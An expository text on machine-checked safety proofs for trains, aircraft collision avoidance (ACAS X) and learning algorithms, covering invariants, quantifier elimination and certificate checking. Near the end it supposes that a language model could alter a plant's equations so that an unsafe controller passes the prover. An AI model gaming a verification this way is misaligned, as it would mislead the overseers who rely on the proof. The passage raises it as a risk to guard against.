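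KeYmaera X proves the train's safety formula by breaking it into smaller formulas until only arithmetic is left.

| Step | Who or what does it |
|---|---|
| Turn init into a list of assumptions | the prover |
| Replace the loop with an invariant, which leaves three formulas to prove | a person supplies the invariant |
| Split [α; β]P into [α][β]P, and [α ∪ β]P into [α]P and [β]P | the prover |
| Replace the differential equation with its solution | the prover, if a usable solution exists |
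| Decide the remaining inequalities | quantifier elimination, if they are simple enough |

For the branch in which the train accelerates, these steps leave the following formula:

```
A > 0,  B > 0,  v ≥ 0,  0 ≤ t ≤ T,
e − p > vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B)
   →   e − (p + vt + At²/2) > (v + At)²/(2B)
```

The remaining claim is about seven real numbers, and a computer can decide whether it is true. It no longer contains the loop, the choice between actions or the differential equation.

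Only the invariant needed human insight, because someone had to think of using the braking distance. In harder problems, a person may also have to work around an unsolvable differential equation or simplify the arithmetic by hand. *Chemical Case Studies in KeYmaera X* (Bohrer, 2022) reports that user effort varies greatly between proofs. The prover's default procedure solves many simple problems automatically. For the rest, users combine tactics, small programs that each carry out one proof technique.

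A badly written tactic can waste time but can't produce a false theorem, because every tactic has to work through a small core that checks each step. The core has 1,700 lines of code, according to CPS-VO's *KeYmaera X* page. It doesn't include the decision procedure for arithmetic, whose answers the prover accepts without checking. In the aircraft proofs below, the commercial program Mathematica supplied those answers.

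### Equations without a usable solution

Air resistance is a good example of how a proof can manage without a solution. With it, full braking follows v′ = −B − cv², whose solution quantifier elimination can't handle. But the proof only needs to know that the margin, (e − p) − v²/(2B), doesn't shrink. The margin changes at the rate

−v − (v/B)·v′ = −v + (v/B)(B + cv²) = cv³/B

This is never negative while the train moves forwards, so the margin never shrinks. The argument uses the differential equation but not its solution. Logicians use the term "differential invariant" for a condition that stays true as a system follows a differential equation.

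The proof for acceleration takes two steps. First, the rate v′ = A − cv² is never more than A, so after t seconds the speed is at most v + At. Second, because the speed is bounded this way, the train travels at most vt + At²/2 metres in that time. The old guard for accelerating is therefore still safe.

Checking a differential invariant is usually routine, but finding one can be hard. Kabra and colleagues use a tool called Pegasus to search for candidates. In one of their test problems, a parachutist must stay below a speed limit until landing. The exact solution contains hyperbolic functions. Pegasus instead finds that a parachutist falling slower than terminal speed, at which air resistance balances gravity, will never exceed it.

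That is enough for a safe envelope but not for a very permissive one. Suppose the limit is 10 m/s, the terminal speed with an open parachute is 5 m/s, and the parachutist is falling at 7 m/s. Opening the parachute would be safe because it would slow the fall, but the envelope doesn't allow it because the invariant covers only parachutists already falling slower than 5 m/s.

### Why the arithmetic can take forever

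Quantifier elimination removes phrases such as "for every x" and "there is an x" from a formula about real numbers. For example, "there is an x with x² + bx + c = 0" is true exactly when b² − 4c ≥ 0, which doesn't contain x. The procedure works on every formula built from polynomial equations and inequalities. Once it has removed all the variables, the result is either true or false.

In the worst case, computation time grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables. If n variables took 2^(2ⁿ) steps, three variables would take 256 steps, five would take about 4.3 billion, and the seven in the train formula would take about 3 × 10³⁸. Practical formulas often take much less time. KeYmaera X took only 9 seconds to check the envelope that CESAR found for the train.

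The way a formula is written also makes a big difference. In another of Kabra and colleagues' test problems, a car drives at constant speed, can turn left, turn right or go straight, and must avoid a single point. CESAR's first version of the invariant used more than a dozen conditions on the car's position and velocity, joined by "and" and "or", to express only that the car is not at the obstacle.

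Without simplifying formulas between steps, CESAR got stuck on one quantifier elimination and ran out of time after 20 minutes. With simplification, the same elimination took 70 milliseconds and the whole problem took 26 seconds. For the seven problems CESAR could solve either way, simplification shortened the solutions by 5% to 92%. Kabra and colleagues note that the doubly exponential running time of quantifier elimination still limits how complex a problem CESAR can handle.

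### What the aircraft proofs cost

The envelope for the aircraft networks in the section on verifying networks comes from a proof about ACAS X, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, explain how they derived the envelope.

They started by defining an advisory as safe if, at every moment along the resulting flight path, the other aircraft is more than 500 feet away horizontally or more than 100 feet away vertically. A computer can't evaluate "at every moment" directly, so they needed an equivalent formula without quantifiers. Quantifier elimination often gives very large results that are hard to interpret, so they worked out a formula for the boundary of the safe region by hand from its geometry, then proved that this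 formula is equivalent to the original definition.

In a longer article, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2017) give the number of variables as 18. By the formula above, the number of steps in the worst case would have almost 79,000 digits. They spent most of the proof effort simplifying the arithmetic. They had first tried to prove safety directly from the geometric description, which was significantly harder.

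*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) extends the proofs to aircraft that manoeuvre unpredictably and reports how long each proof is.

| What the proof says about an advisory | Other aircraft | Tactic steps | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe forever | flies straight | 163 | 18 s |
| Safe forever | varies its vertical speed | 196 | 35 s |
| Safe forever | varies the horizontal closing speed | 242 | 35 s |
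| Safe for a limited time | flies straight | 540 | 112 s |
| Safe for a limited time | varies its vertical speed | 724 | 319 s |
| A later advisory can still keep it safe | flies straight | 3,402 | 1,786 s |
| A later advisory can still keep it safe | varies its vertical speed | 2,782 | 1,404 s |

The number of tactic steps is only a rough measure of human effort, because the same theorem can have a long or a short proof. The last proof in the table is shorter than the one above it, even though its model is harder, because the researchers had learned to organize the cases better.

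Much of the manual work consisted of helping Mathematica by splitting formulas into cases, supplying values for quantified variables, abbreviating long terms, and selecting the assumptions that mattered for each inequality. Even so, quantifier elimination took 1,163 of the 1,404 seconds in the last row, and failed attempts accounted for 916 of those seconds. Still, half an hour of computing is a small burden compared with writing thousands of steps.

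Jeannin and colleagues had a practical reason to prove the harder property, that a later advisory can still keep the aircraft safe. ACAS X often starts with a mild advisory and strengthens it later if necessary, so that it doesn't disturb pilots too early. When they compared the system's advice with their safe regions, it failed the "safe forever" condition in about 15 billion of 196 billion situations in which another advisory would have passed. ACAS X could resolve many of these encounters by issuing further advisories. With the harder property as the condition, they found between 32 million and 899 million such cases among 648 billion, depending on how quickly and how hard the pilot reacts. The proof of this property is also longer, with about 20 times as many steps as the "safe forever" proof when the other aircraft flies straight.

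### How a small change breaks a proof

Adding a time limit to the advisories changes only a few lines of the ACAS X model, but it breaks the invariant. Suppose an advisory is safe for the next ten seconds. Three seconds later, it is only guaranteed to be safe for another seven, so the original ten-second claim may no longer be true. Jeannin and colleagues repaired the proof by putting the remaining time into the invariant.

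A delay in the train's brakes causes the same problem. Suppose the brakes respond half a second after the command, and the train coasts until then. At 20 m/s it now needs 110 m to stop instead of 100 m, so the obvious new invariant is e − p > v/2 + v²/(2B). If the controller brakes with 111 m left, the train stops in time. But a quarter of a second later, it is still moving at 20 m/s with 106 m left, so the invariant is false.

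The correct invariant counts only the remaining delay. That requires a second clock in the model, which the proof has to handle in every branch. The prover can still split the new program automatically, but someone has to find the new invariant and may have to simplify the arithmetic again.

Proof scripts can also fail for trivial reasons. A step that refers to an assumption as the third in a list will go wrong if the new model has an extra assumption before it. In 2017, *The KeYmaera X Proof IDE* still described portable and repeatable proofs as future work.

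Proving a more general theorem at the start can avoid repeated work. The train's proof holds for all values of A, B and T, so it still applies to a train with new brakes once the new braking value is substituted. Fulton and Platzer's model updates, which change a formula and its proof script together, extend this reuse to a few changes in the equations.

In *Verified Train Controllers for the Federal Railroad Administration Train Kinematics Model*, Kabra, Mitsch and Platzer use a far more detailed train model, in which stopping distance depends on competing forces from the brakes and the track. According to Symbolaris' *Case Study* of this work, they verified a general symbolic model and then substituted the physical formulas. *Designing a Verified Train Protection System* (2023) explains that further substitutions adapt the result to a particular railway and its trains, and a verified conversion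 then produces code from the proof.

The general proof still takes a lot of work to produce. *Train Verification and Control Envelope Synthesis* (Kabra, 2023), the outline of a talk, describes the train case study as "human effort intensive" and presents automatic envelope construction as the next step. CESAR now finds the envelope for the simple train in 14 seconds, but Kabra and colleagues tested by hand whether its envelopes are the most permissive ones.

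### Proofs about learning algorithms

A theorem about a learning algorithm needs no model of a train, but it does need a lot of probability theory. The easiest case is value iteration, a relative of Q-learning for learners that already know the probability of every transition. It doesn't correct one table entry after each observation, but recalculates the whole table at once:

new Q(s, a) = expected reward + γ · expected value of max_b Q(s′, b)

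Applying this update to two tables shrinks the largest difference between them to at most γ times its previous size. The update leaves the correct table unchanged, so after k updates the error in any other table is at most γᵏ times its starting value. With γ = 0.9, fifty updates reduce the error to at most about 0.5% of its starting value.

This argument takes a few lines on paper, but a proof checker also needs exact definitions of the learning problem, probability and expected value, and a proof that the correct table exists. Vajjha, Shinnar, Fulton and colleagues wrote the argument in this form for the Coq proof checker in *CertRL* (2020).

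The proof for Q-learning is harder because the algorithm observes one random outcome at a time instead of an average, so a single update can make the table worse. The proof has to show that these errors cancel out in the long run. For that, the step sizes must add up to infinity, so that the learner can recover from any bad start, and their squares must have a finite sum, so that the noise dies away. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meets both conditions. The learner has to keep trying every action in every state. The proof must also deal with observations that aren't independent, because each state depends on the one before.

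Zhang's 2025 proof, written for the Lean proof checker, deals with all this. It relies mainly on the Robbins–Siegmund theorem, which gives conditions under which a random quantity that tends to decrease must converge. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) lists the same theorem among those that justify certificates for machines with random behaviour. Some of the groundwork for learning theory could therefore help with safety proofs too.

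Shielded learners don't need these proofs to be safe, because the shield's guarantee doesn't depend on the learning algorithm.

### Letting a fast tool search and the prover check

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Abate describes a way to use this for certificates such as barrier functions. A neural network learns a candidate from sampled states, and a solver then tries to prove that the candidate meets the required conditions everywhere. If the proof fails, training continues. The search can involve any amount of guesswork, because only the solver's final check has to be reliable.

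*From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to control envelopes. Numerical tools can find an invariant set for a machine with many variables much faster than a person with a theorem prover. But these tools round their calculations, and their code is complicated and highly tuned. Hellwig and colleagues point out that nobody has formally verified any of the tools that use zonotopes, a particularly efficient way to represent sets.

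A zonotope consists of all points c + Gλ, where c is its centre, G is a matrix, and each entry of λ is between −1 and 1. In one dimension it is an interval, and in two dimensions it is typically a polygon whose opposite sides are parallel.

The method has four steps:

1. A numerical tool finds a zonotope of states and actions. If the machine starts a control cycle inside it, the machine should stay safe throughout the cycle and be able to choose an action at the end that keeps it inside.
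2. The method converts the tool's rounded numbers into exact fractions.
3. KeYmaera X encloses the motion during one cycle between polynomials, with a proved bound on the error.
4. The prover checks that the enclosure at the end of the cycle lies inside the zonotope, and that the enclosure of the whole cycle lies inside the safe region.

The last step would normally be a problem for quantifier elimination. The zonotopes typically have 10 to 20 columns in G, and each column adds a variable, so the cost would be prohibitive. The numerical tool therefore also supplies a witness, a set of numbers from which the prover can confirm the answer. To show that the zonotope with centre c and matrix G lies inside the one with centre b and matrix H, it is enough to find a matrix Γ and a vector β with

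HΓ = G,  b − c = Hβ,  and ‖(Γ, β)‖ ≤ 1

where the norm is the largest sum of absolute values in any row. For example, the interval from 1 to 3 has centre 2 and G = 1, and the interval from −1 to 7 has centre 3 and H = 4. The witness is Γ = 1/4 and β = 1/4. Both equations hold, and the two numbers add up to 1/2, so the first interval lies inside the second. In higher dimensions the search for a witness is a standard optimization problem, and the check is still just multiplication and addition.

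Rounding complicates this a little. To show that the interval from −1 to 1 lies inside the interval from −3 to 3, the exact witness is Γ = 1/3. A computer might return 0.333333, and 3 × 0.333333 isn't exactly 1, so the check would fail even though the first interval fits well inside the second. Exact calculation would avoid the problem, but Hellwig and colleagues say it is orders of magnitude slower. They instead prove a version of the theorem that allows a small mismatch in the first equation if the norm is far enough below 1 to make up for it.

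The two published examples are a 1 kg mass pushed along a line and a model of a jet engine. Each has only two state variables, so they don't test whether the method works on systems with more. In both cases, Hellwig and colleagues checked the last step by looking at a plot, although they note that their theorem could provide a formal proof.

The published error bounds for the mass also appear to leave out its disturbances. After one 0.1-second cycle, the bound on its position error is about a ten-millionth of a metre, but the disturbance alone could move the mass by 1 cm. The theorems show how a complete machine-checked proof would work, but the examples don't yet contain one.

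The result is also less general than a symbolic formula, because the numerical tool works with specific parameter values. A heavier mass or a weaker motor requires a new computation, whereas the train's invariant covers every braking rate.

### Proofs written by language models

Language models can now help people write proofs that used to need an expert in the proof checker. Zhang produced the Q-learning proof this way in three months of part-time work, and Lean checked every step. Experts spent about 20 person-years verifying the operating-system kernel seL4, although a kernel is much larger than a learning algorithm.

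The same approach should suit controllers. A language model could propose invariants, write tactics, simplify the arithmetic and repair a proof after the system model changes, and KeYmaera X would reject any incorrect step. These tasks make up most of the effort in the ACAS X proofs.

The physics is a bigger obstacle. The seL4 proof is about code that people run, while the train proof is about equations that someone wrote to describe a train. A language model that can't complete a proof might also change the equations to make the proof work, for example by adding the condition e − p > v²/(2B) to the plant. The plant would then cut off every run at the point where the train gets too close to e to stop in time, so even a controller that always accelerates would be provably safe. KeYmaera X would accept the proof because the formula is valid.

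Someone who knows about trains therefore has to read the model and the safety property, which is much less work than reading the proof. The ACAS X model in the last row of the table has 17 lines, plus the definition of its safe region, while its proof has 2,782 tactic steps. But the reader of that model needs to know how pilots and aircraft behave, and whether "safe forever" is the right requirement.

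An automatic proof also wouldn't show that the theorem applies to the system in service. Jeannin and colleagues note that industrial systems are rarely designed for verification. ACAS X takes its advice from a table that its designers produced by optimization, so the researchers had to compare the table with their safe regions. Checking all 648 billion situations in it took about eight days on 480 processor cores.

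In some of these situations, the advice itself created the danger. In one, the two aircraft would have passed each other safely, but the table's advice was not to climb. Following that advice would have led to a near-collision unless a later advisory corrected it. The developers had found the same behaviour in simulations and were already changing it. In flight, ACAS X also interpolates between the stored situations, and the comparison didn't cover the interpolated values. Jeannin and colleagues therefore call the comparison a thorough test of the table, not a verification.
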